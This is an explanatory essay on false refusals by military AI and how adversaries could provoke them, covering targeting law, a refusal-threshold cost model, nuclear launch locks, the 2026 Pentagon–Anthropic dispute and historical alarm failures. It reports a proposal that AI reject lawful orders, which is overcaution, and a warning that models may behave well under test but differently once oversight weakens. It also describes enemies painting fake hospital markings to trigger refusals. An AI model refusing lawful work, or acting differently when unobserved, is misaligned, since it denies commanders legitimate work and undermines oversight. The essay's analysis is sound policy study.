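# False refusals in combat AI and how adversaries could provoke them

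## What it means for a combat AI to refuse, and how a refusal can be wrong

Refusal-capable AI is military AI that can decline a request, withhold a recommendation or stop an attack on legal or ethical grounds. The term covers chatbots that answer staff officers' questions, software that ranks targets, and weapons that can break off an attack. Its usual purpose is to keep software from helping soldiers break the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which limits whom and what a force may attack. But such a system can also refuse a lawful order by mistake, and an enemy who understands the system may try to cause that mistake.

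In an invented example, an army is hunting a rocket launcher that has fired on its positions twice since dawn. A reconnaissance crew finds it in a walled yard, among houses that have been empty for days. The commander consults a military lawyer and orders a strike by a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target. In the last minute, the onboard software detects red and white shapes on a shed roof, estimates a one-in-five chance that the yard is a medical post, and breaks off the dive. The shapes are actually a torn tarpaulin, and twenty minutes later the launcher fires again and kills four soldiers.

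The order was lawful, so this was a false refusal. If the launcher's crew had hung the tarpaulin there to stop the strike, it would have been a provoked refusal, which is a false refusal that an adversary causes on purpose. Some ways of provoking one would also be perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in a legal protection. The opposite mistake is false compliance, in which the AI obeys an unlawful order. That would have happened if the yard had really held a field hospital and the munition had attacked it as ordered.

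### Where a refusal can occur

*Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) defines refusal broadly, as a computer system rejecting or departing from an instruction to stay consistent with a higher goal. Refusal in this sense is already common. For example, a chatbot will decline to count to a million or to explain how to make mustard gas.

In a headquarters, an officer might ask a language model for a summary of targeting options or a draft order, and the model might answer that it cannot help. The officer sees the refusal at once and can rephrase the question, try another tool or do the work by hand. The harm is mostly delay, though that can matter a good deal during an operation.

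A decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets and actions for a human to decide on, can refuse less visibly. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes systems that use groups of sensors and movement analysis to detect civilians passing through an area, and that look for visual symbols such as those on humanitarian sites. These systems can pause an engagement when they detect a risk. A pause shows up on a screen, but if the software leaves a target off its list, the commander may never learn that there was a decision to make.

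Refusal by the weapon itself comes last in the sequence, often when nobody has time to contest it. In Holland Michel's example, a weapon receives a command to destroy a target that turns out to be close to many civilians, and the hope is that it will not comply. Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", a software check between a robot's decision to fire and its gun, would operate at this level. The best argument for letting a weapon refuse is that it has the most recent view of the target, but that view is also narrow. The munition over the yard had a camera but no information about what the reconnaissance crew had seen that morning.

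Public debate in 2026 often treated a model's refusals and the limits its maker writes into a contract as the same thing. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes two such contractual limits. Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of American citizens or in weapons that fire with no human involvement. (The dispute went to court, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon won on appeal.) A contractual limit rules out a whole category of use in advance, lawful or not, and involves no judgement about any particular order, so an enemy in the field cannot trigger it with a painted roof. Udinmwen's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (2026), by contrast, reported a request about how often the model itself declines.

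Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes rules of engagement as official directives that tell forces when, where, how and against whom they may use force. These rules must stay within the law and are often stricter than it. A commander might forbid all strikes within 500 metres of a school even where the law would permit some. Software that holds fire under such a rule is carrying out a superior's order, and objections to the result should go to that superior. It becomes unclear who made the decision when the log does not show whether the system applied the commander's rule or made its own estimate of what the law allows.

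### The law that decides whether a refusal was false

The basic rule is distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. It is set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, deception and civilian protection. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but distinction also binds states as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as obligatory. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) stresses that the principle governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. Nobody can therefore certify a refusal function as lawful once and for all, because behaviour that is right over a village may be wrong over a trench line.

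Proportionality applies even when the target is military. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Articles of War's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* points out that the attacker has to give that advantage a value or weight. Software can count people in a camera image, but it is much less likely to have the information needed to judge the advantage, such as that a launcher is the last one covering a river crossing. A system that underrates the advantage will refuse strikes that the law permits.

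Article 57(2) also obliges attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify that an objective is military, but states interpret "feasible" differently. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares national manuals and finds that the American ones require reasonable precautions, with allowance for conserving resources and completing the mission. The German manual requires every responsible leader to choose the means and methods that minimise civilian harm. A system tuned to the German text would presumably refuse some orders that an American lawyer would approve.

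Most of the difficulty comes from doubt about the target. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. The US Department of Defense long rejected any such presumption. Its 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained none, and gave a reason directly relevant to provoked refusals, which was that fighters who hide among civilians might exploit the presumption and so put more civilians at risk. The department reversed its position in 2023, and commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

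Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), think the reversal went too far. They argue that the treaty's rule applies only where there is doubt, whereas the new American text makes protection the starting point for every target. They also show how loosely some treaty parties apply the rule. Britain limits it to "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Michael Schmitt, writing in the same series, supports the change and reads it as leaving room for attack despite some doubt. None of them gives a figure for the certainty needed to overcome the presumption. Arthur van Coller's contribution to the series records complaints from two other lawyers, Brian Cox and Geoffrey Corn, that the manual never states how much is required.

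Soldiers must obey lawful orders. In Britain, as Grimal and Pollard note, disobeying one can bring up to ten years in prison. Soldiers must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders, which are those a person of ordinary understanding would recognise as criminal. An American soldier who carries out an unlawful order can plead obedience unless they knew it was unlawful or any person of ordinary sense would have known. The law does not require a private to make a full legal assessment of each order.

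These two bodies of law set different thresholds for refusal. The law on orders requires a subordinate to obey unless the order is plainly illegal, which amounts to refusing only when close to certain. An attacker, however, must hold fire on much weaker evidence under the rule on doubt. A loitering munition is in both positions because it receives an order and is also the last sensor to observe the target. Its designers have to decide which position to model, since the law does not settle the question.

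### Two errors and the refusal threshold

Any order is either lawful or unlawful, and the system either complies or refuses.

| | The order is lawful | The order is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **The system complies** | Correct: the attack goes ahead | False compliance: protected people or sites suffer an unlawful attack |
| **The system refuses** | False refusal: a lawful target survives and may do harm | Correct: the refusal prevents a violation |

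*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military law, defines a "False Refusal Rate" as the share of doctrinally valid questions that a model declines to answer because of its safety filters. The rate is useful, but it doesn't count the times a model fails to refuse when it should, so a model that agreed to everything would get a perfect score.

How sure should a system be before it refuses? Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful, given everything the system can detect. Let C_R be the cost of a false refusal and C_C the cost of false compliance, and measure both against a correct decision, which costs nothing. Refusing is a mistake only if the order was lawful, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × C_R. Complying is a mistake only if the order was unlawful, so its expected cost is p × C_C. The system should refuse when complying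 has the higher expected cost:

p × C_C > (1 − p) × C_R

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_R / (C_R + C_C)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold, and the system refuses when the estimated probability of unlawfulness is above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they can be measured in any common unit.

In the yard example, p was 0.2. Suppose that wrongly striking a medical post does 90 units of harm. If the launcher has run out of rockets and a second drone can come back in an hour, a false refusal might do 10. The threshold is then 10/(10 + 90), or 0.10, and the system should refuse, because the expected harm is 8 from refusing and 18 from striking. If the launcher is instead about to fire on a crowded barracks and a false refusal would do 60 units of harm, the threshold rises to 60/(60 + 90), or 0.40. The expected harm is now 48 from refusing and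 still 18 from striking, so the system should strike, even though hitting a medical post would be the worse mistake.

Norway's manual comes close to this reasoning in words. So does Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, which asked the US government whether the certainty it required varied with the target's value and the urgency of striking. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) also question treating certainty as one fixed threshold. The formula is not a statement of the law, however, and does not entitle a commander to bomb a school by assigning C_C a small value. People will also disagree about the values of C_C and C_R. Schmitt and Jensen (2026), in *Law as “Friction”*, argue that analysts who see legal compliance only as a constraint regularly misjudge its effects. Such an analyst would probably count C_R carefully and leave things out of C_C. The formula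 also offers only two choices, while a real system can often circle, look again or ask a human. Despite these limits, someone who programs a refusal has to choose a number, or a rule that works like one.

Moving the threshold cannot remove both errors. Raising it makes the system obey some orders it would have refused, and unless all those refusals were false, it will now carry out some unlawful attacks. Lowering it does the reverse. The made-up figures below show two systems that each judge 1,000 orders, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful.

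| System | Threshold | False refusals (of 900 lawful orders) | False compliance (of 100 unlawful orders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker discrimination | 0.10 | 180 | 10 |
| Weaker discrimination | 0.40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better discrimination | 0.10 | 60 | 4 |
| Better discrimination | 0.40 | 20 | 15 |

At a given refusal threshold, a system can refuse fewer lawful orders and also obey fewer unlawful ones only if it gets better at telling the two apart, through better sensors, better training or more of the information that the commander has. Nuclear weapons designers call a related problem the always/never dilemma, because a weapon must always work on a valid order and never work without one.

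The weaker system at 0.10 stops 90 of the 100 unlawful orders, but it issues 270 refusals to do so, and two thirds of them are wrong. In a disciplined force, unlawful orders should be much rarer than one in ten. With the same error rates and only 10 unlawful orders in 1,000, the system would produce 198 false refusals and 9 correct ones. A crew that has experienced 22 false refusals for every correct one will want to override the system.

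An adversary can cause more false refusals by making lawful targets look unlawful, which reduces the system's ability to tell the two apart. The lower the threshold for refusing, the less deception this takes. False evidence that raises p, the estimated probability that the target is unlawful, from 0.05 to 0.15 stops the strike if the threshold is 0.10 but not if it is 0.40. Raising the threshold is the obvious defence against provoked refusals, but it puts patients in real hospitals at greater risk because the hospitals' markings then count for less.

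### Why some writers want machines that refuse, and others do not

Grimal and Pollard make perhaps the boldest case for refusal. They would let an advanced AI reject even a lawful order if it detected a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation behind it, which means the AI would be designed to make false refusals. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's error for everyone's good. A footnote in their paper also contains a counterexample, the malfunctioning anti-stall system that led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet in 2019.

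Others reach a similar position more cautiously. Holland Michel observes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to do so would be less objectionable. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in general to decline unlawful instructions, because they fear "AI henchmen" that serve their principals whatever the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines their proposal. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025), Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber official, argues from the military's own interest. Eoyang accepts that civilian safeguards against helping people kill make little sense in an army, but argues that an army still has reason to want software that blocks or reports a disgruntled insider who asks for help selling secrets.

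Some objections are technical. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following laws demands far more of a machine than people tend to realise, because the rules are of many kinds, their terms shift in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning across everything the agent knows. Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can make legal compliance last, and warns that systems may appear law-abiding in tests but behave differently once oversight weakens. If these objections are right, a force could face false refusals while gaining little of the intended protection.

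Holland Michel's own objection would still apply if the technical problems were fixed. When a machine prevents someone from breaking the law, that person has not chosen to comply with it, and the more the machine takes over that choice, the less the person acts as a legal agent. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) go further, suggesting that autonomous weapons could clash with the humanitarian ethos behind the law even if they followed every rule. Holland Michel's objection seems strongest against a weapon that silently overrides its operator. It is weaker against a system that pauses, gives its reason and leaves the decision to the commander, although that design also lets the commander override a correct refusal.

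## Nuclear launch locks and the Pentagon's 2026 demand for AI that does not refuse

The always/never dilemma is the demand that a nuclear weapon work on every valid order and never without one. It is older than military AI. Writers on nuclear strategy usually credit the term to the political scientist Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) studied civilian control of the American arsenal. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) introduced the idea to general readers through a history of nuclear weapons accidents. In the best known, a Titan II missile exploded in its Arkansas silo in 1980, and the blast threw the warhead clear without detonating it.

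The two aims conflict because any lock, code or second signature that can stop an unauthorised launch can also stop an authorised one, if the lock jams or the code goes missing. Specialists call the "always" aim positive control and the "never" aim negative control. A lock that jams on a valid order is like a false refusal, and an unauthorised launch is roughly like false compliance.

The American military tries to measure positive control. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and complete every step needed to commit a weapon in time. Those steps include decoding the message, authenticating it and unlocking the weapon, so a lock that failed to open on a valid order would lower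 the estimate. The instruction also grades the radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos, marking a link green if it works 99 per cent of the time over a year and red if it works less than 96 per cent of the time.

Such high standards make sense because small chances of failure add up across steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch order has to pass five steps, each of which succeeds 99 per cent of the time independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 per cent, of the time. A sixth check of the same quality lowers that to about 94.1 per cent, so about one more valid order in every hundred fails. Hayes points out that the planners leave these steps out of their main estimate of whether a warhead will reach its target, because that estimate assumes the crews have already received a valid order. The overall probability is therefore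 unknown, and Hayes fears that commanders may trust the system more than they should.

### Warhead locks and the Minuteman panel

A permissive action link is a lock, in or attached to a nuclear weapon, that prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied forces had partial control of some of them. The US military had long resisted the idea because officers feared losing their independence. They also feared that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis, which is the usual objection to any machine that can refuse a command.

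*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that the locks are meant to protect warheads in transit and storage and to keep anyone who steals one from using it. Technicians unlock the warheads for silo and submarine missiles before fitting them, so other barriers have to prevent an unauthorised launch once such a missile is on alert.

One of those barriers is behind the famous story that the launch code for American nuclear missiles was 00000000. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar at Princeton. It concerns a panel in the underground centres from which crews controlled their missiles, not the locks on the warheads. The panel supplied a code for an "enable" command, without which the missiles would ignore the crew's launch keys. Blair said that the crews knew the code until 1977, and that their checklist told them to make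 sure the panel showed eight zeros. He said this was because Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, worried that real codes might not be available when it needed them.

In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel's eight thumbwheels and includes a picture of it. Its launch checklist has a crew member turn the enable switch but includes no step for entering a code. Unlock codes first appear in the March 1978 edition, which adds a step for dialling one in. The Air Force had illustrated its denial with the newer panel without mentioning the change.

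Blair's case is much stronger than the denial, which doesn't account for the 1973 manual. The denial might be defensible on a very narrow reading, since a setting that everyone knows and nobody changes is hardly a code.

Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977 explains why the panel changed. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. This undermined the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the command needed a technical substitute. It removed the enable code from the launch centres and arranged for higher headquarters to send it with the launch order. The Air Force accepted a lock that could actually stop a launch when the lock allowed it to relax a different safeguard. Blair calls this the first technical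 obstacle to an unauthorised Minuteman launch. It came 15 years after the missile.

Negative control could be crude in other ways. The 1962 crew manual warned that, after one kind of alarm, a single further fault could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only measure left was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile.

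The modern system has more checks, but the dilemma remains. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card, and crews compare the codes they receive with ones in their safes. For a limited strike, the president can release a selective unlock code that works only for particular missiles. But a president who expects to lose contact has a reason to release the universal code, which would let crews fire all their missiles. Two of the ten people who control a squadron of 50 missiles could then launch without further permission. Replacing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines might need weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires, and they recommend relying less on limited nuclear strikes.

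### The demand for "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over a version of the same problem. The Pentagon wanted software that would always be available for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to be sure that its software would never be used for two particular purposes. With nuclear weapons, one government is responsible for both the "always" and the "never" requirements, but in this dispute a supplier was trying to set part of the "never" requirement.

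Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history of the Pentagon's demand in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (a post previously titled Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

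Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The objection to autonomous warfare could lapse as models improve, but a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not answer the objection to surveillance, which is about gaps in the law.

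Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

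The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was not about Claude declining an order. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Refusals by the model did come up once. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in their briefs, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency considered the limits malicious or even negligent. It looks like a fairly ordinary false refusal, in which a model tuned for the general public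 refused requests from people whose job is to study dangerous diseases.

### Why officials feared a veto

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, set out the Pentagon's main case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases and back doors, and described the usage limits as the company's attempt to give itself an "operational veto". Hegseth had said in January that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

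Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. In a later declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for permission for an exception to one of its two limits. Lin treated this as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can offer a phone call as a concession and a commander can still find it alarming to need that company's permission during a battle.

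In another complaint, Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and nobody identified any step the company had taken to prevent it.

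The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model running on military systems. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It then relied on the concern that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its moral and policy judgements.

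That worry applies to refusals in general. A buyer cannot tell from a model's parameters which orders it will refuse. Tests help, but they cover only the situations that the testers think of. A maker could deliberately train its model to refuse certain operations without writing any limit into the contract, or could cause such refusals by accident through poor training. Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had shown no reason to suspect this one of planning to. This is a good answer to an accusation of sabotage, but it reassures a commander less about unintended refusals, because they can happen without bad faith.

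### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had weakened the government's case by emailing Amodei about the draft contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

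Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer agreed that courts should be able to review national security claims, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is an argument about positive control and doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad motives.

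A second designation rested on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had responded to fears of a kill switch by pointing out that it had none. This did not reassure the judges, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version for ever.

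This reasoning could extend beyond contracts to training. If training a model counts as manipulating it, and no bad motive is necessary, then a company that openly trains its model to decline unlawful orders might also pose a supply-chain risk in the majority's sense. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

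The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both decisions can stand, and the ruling against Anthropic still excludes the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, updated in mid-November, lists the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

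The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported in September that 90 per cent of that work had already moved.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The clearest evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from the models is in OpenAI contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The papers expand a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, "Mission Models", which the papers define as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". The papers do not specify a target rate or what kinds of request the models should accept.

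The status of this wording is disputed. OpenAI told the outlet that the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

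Some facts cast doubt on these denials. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. Both parties also signed a separate paper on 6 February indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number. But government offices do sometimes release the wrong file, and two versions of a contract can carry the same number while negotiations continue. The Pentagon had not produced the correct document when the article appeared. A later agreement, which OpenAI signed on 27 February to put its models on classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon did not get the clause, but the papers still show that it asked for such models.

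Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the outlet that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The phrase could also mean only that a model should not refuse legitimate military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a public product but would be a nuisance in a targeting cell. Tests of language models on lawful military requests, covered in a later section, suggest that such refusals are a real problem for military users.

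Even on the milder reading, the wording is badly chosen. It shares the weakness of the measure in *ARMOR 2025*, and it also counts correct refusals against a model. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unlawful (these figures are also invented), a model that refuses only those 20 has a refusal rate of 2 per cent and does worse under the clause than one that obeys everything. A better clause would set separate limits on refusing lawful requests and on complying with unlawful ones. To write it, the Pentagon and the company would have to agree on a set of test requests and on which of them are lawful, and military lawyers would probably disagree about many of them.

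### Where the comparison with a launch lock fails

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for explaining how organisations behave. Strategic Air Command had a panel that could have blocked unauthorised launches, but set it so that it blocked nothing its own crews might do. Similarly, a model tuned to almost never refuse would still have a safeguard, but one that could no longer stop much. In both cases the people responsible for making sure the weapon always worked had more influence over the setting, perhaps because they expected to be blamed if it failed. Military crews have treated troublesome alarms in the same way.

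However, the chain of command controls the codes for a launch lock and can change them or hand them out. A commercial model refuses because a company trained it to, and a general cannot enter a code to remove those refusals. When the United States considered giving Pakistan the technology for permissive action links, Pakistani officials feared that it might contain a kill switch that the Americans could operate. The Pentagon had much the same fears about Anthropic. An armed force that wrote its own refusal rules and set its own refusal threshold would avoid most of this problem, but it would still have to deal with false refusals.

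The deeper difference is that a launch lock checks who gave the order, while a refusing AI has to assess what the order says. The lock opens if the code it receives is correct. It uses no information about the target, so the right code would open it for an unlawful attack as readily as for a lawful one. Only people in the chain of command can judge whether a nuclear order is lawful. A refusing AI must estimate from images, maps and messages how likely the act is to be unlawful, and much of that evidence comes from places that the enemy controls.

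This affects what anyone can learn from testing. Engineers can operate a lock thousands of times in peacetime and count how often it fails on a valid code. For a refusing AI, let r₀ be the rate of false refusals on lawful targets that nobody has disguised, and r₁ the rate on lawful targets that the enemy has made to look protected. If the enemy disguises a share q of its targets, the overall rate of false refusals is

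R = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of lawful attacks on undisguised targets (r₀) and 60 per cent of those on disguised ones (r₁). If the enemy disguises three targets in ten, the overall rate is 21.5 per cent. At eight in ten it is 49 per cent, even though the software has not changed. The enemy chooses the share it disguises (q), and has more reason to raise it when r₁ is higher. Ordinary tests measure r₀, and testers can estimate r₁ only for the tricks they have thought of, so a low refusal rate on a test range may be a poor guide to the rate months into a war.

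An enemy can keep a launch code from arriving by destroying command posts or jamming radio links, which leaves the missiles locked against a valid order. Fear of this seems to have been behind the eight zeros, and today it would give a president a reason to release the universal code early. But the enemy would have to attack a nuclear power's communications, whereas a rocket crew might stop a loitering munition built to spare hospitals just by painting hospital markings. Unlike a launch code, those markings can't be kept secret, because they are useful only if every attacker can recognise them, and this also makes them easy to copy.

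## Warning systems that crews switched off, and one that pilots kept

People who work with an alarm that is usually wrong tend to respond to it more slowly, then ignore it, and sometimes switch it off. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. To a commander, a false refusal is a false alarm about the law that also stops the work. The officers behind the eight zeros feared one failure at the worst moment, but crews usually give up on a warning system because it has already been wrong many times in small ways.

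### Guam, 1997

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill a few miles short of the runway at Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, software that tracks aircraft on radar and alerts an air traffic controller when one is too low or soon will be. But the FAA, which ran the system, had blocked its alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system's full range was 55 nautical miles, so it worked only in a ring one mile wide, about 3.6 per cent of the area it covered. The airport was not in that ring.

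The FAA had done this on purpose. It wanted to get rid of numerous "nuisance" alerts about aircraft in no danger, according to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the crash. Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to use the block until someone found a better solution, but investigators could find no record of the agreement. The block took effect in February 1995. Inspectors noted it that July, but the FAA had no policy on the matter, so nobody had to fix it. A new version of the software kept the block in 1996, and the next inspection report did not mention it.

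In findings reprinted in FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the Board blamed mainly the crew. The captain had prepared and flown the approach badly, and the other two officers had not challenged him effectively. But a working system would have alerted the controller about 64 seconds before impact. The Board judged that long enough for the controller to call the tower, the tower to call the aircraft and the crew to avoid the hill, and it named the blocked alerts as a contributing cause. A simpler system for long-range traffic, which nobody had blocked, did show a warning, but only six seconds before the crash. The aircraft's own ground proximity warning also sounded. The first officer then called for the crew to abandon the approach, but the captain failed to react properly.

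The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with new settings to reduce false alerts, and controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received about 16,000 during the two and a half years of the block, and presumably more under the old settings. One alert in that period would probably have saved more than 200 lives. Controllers who thought the alarm was useless were right by their own experience, which included almost no evidence to the contrary.

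The block also stayed in place after the decision behind it had lapsed. The FAA later tested the same warning system at 23 other sites and found another blocked area, in Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about.

### USS Stark, 1987

Ten years earlier, on 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. According to the investigation report released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the crew had known about the aircraft for almost an hour. The officer in charge of the control room assumed it would fly past. When a radar operator asked permission to send it a standard warning, he answered "No, wait". The ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles, stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes before the first missile hit. The crew never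 fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

Stark may be a case of the cry-wolf effect. The main operator of the ship's SLQ-32, a receiver that detects the radar signals of approaching missiles, had turned off its audible missile alarm, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 article *Stark Report*. He explained afterwards that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. Neither he nor a second operator noticed a missile warning on the screen.

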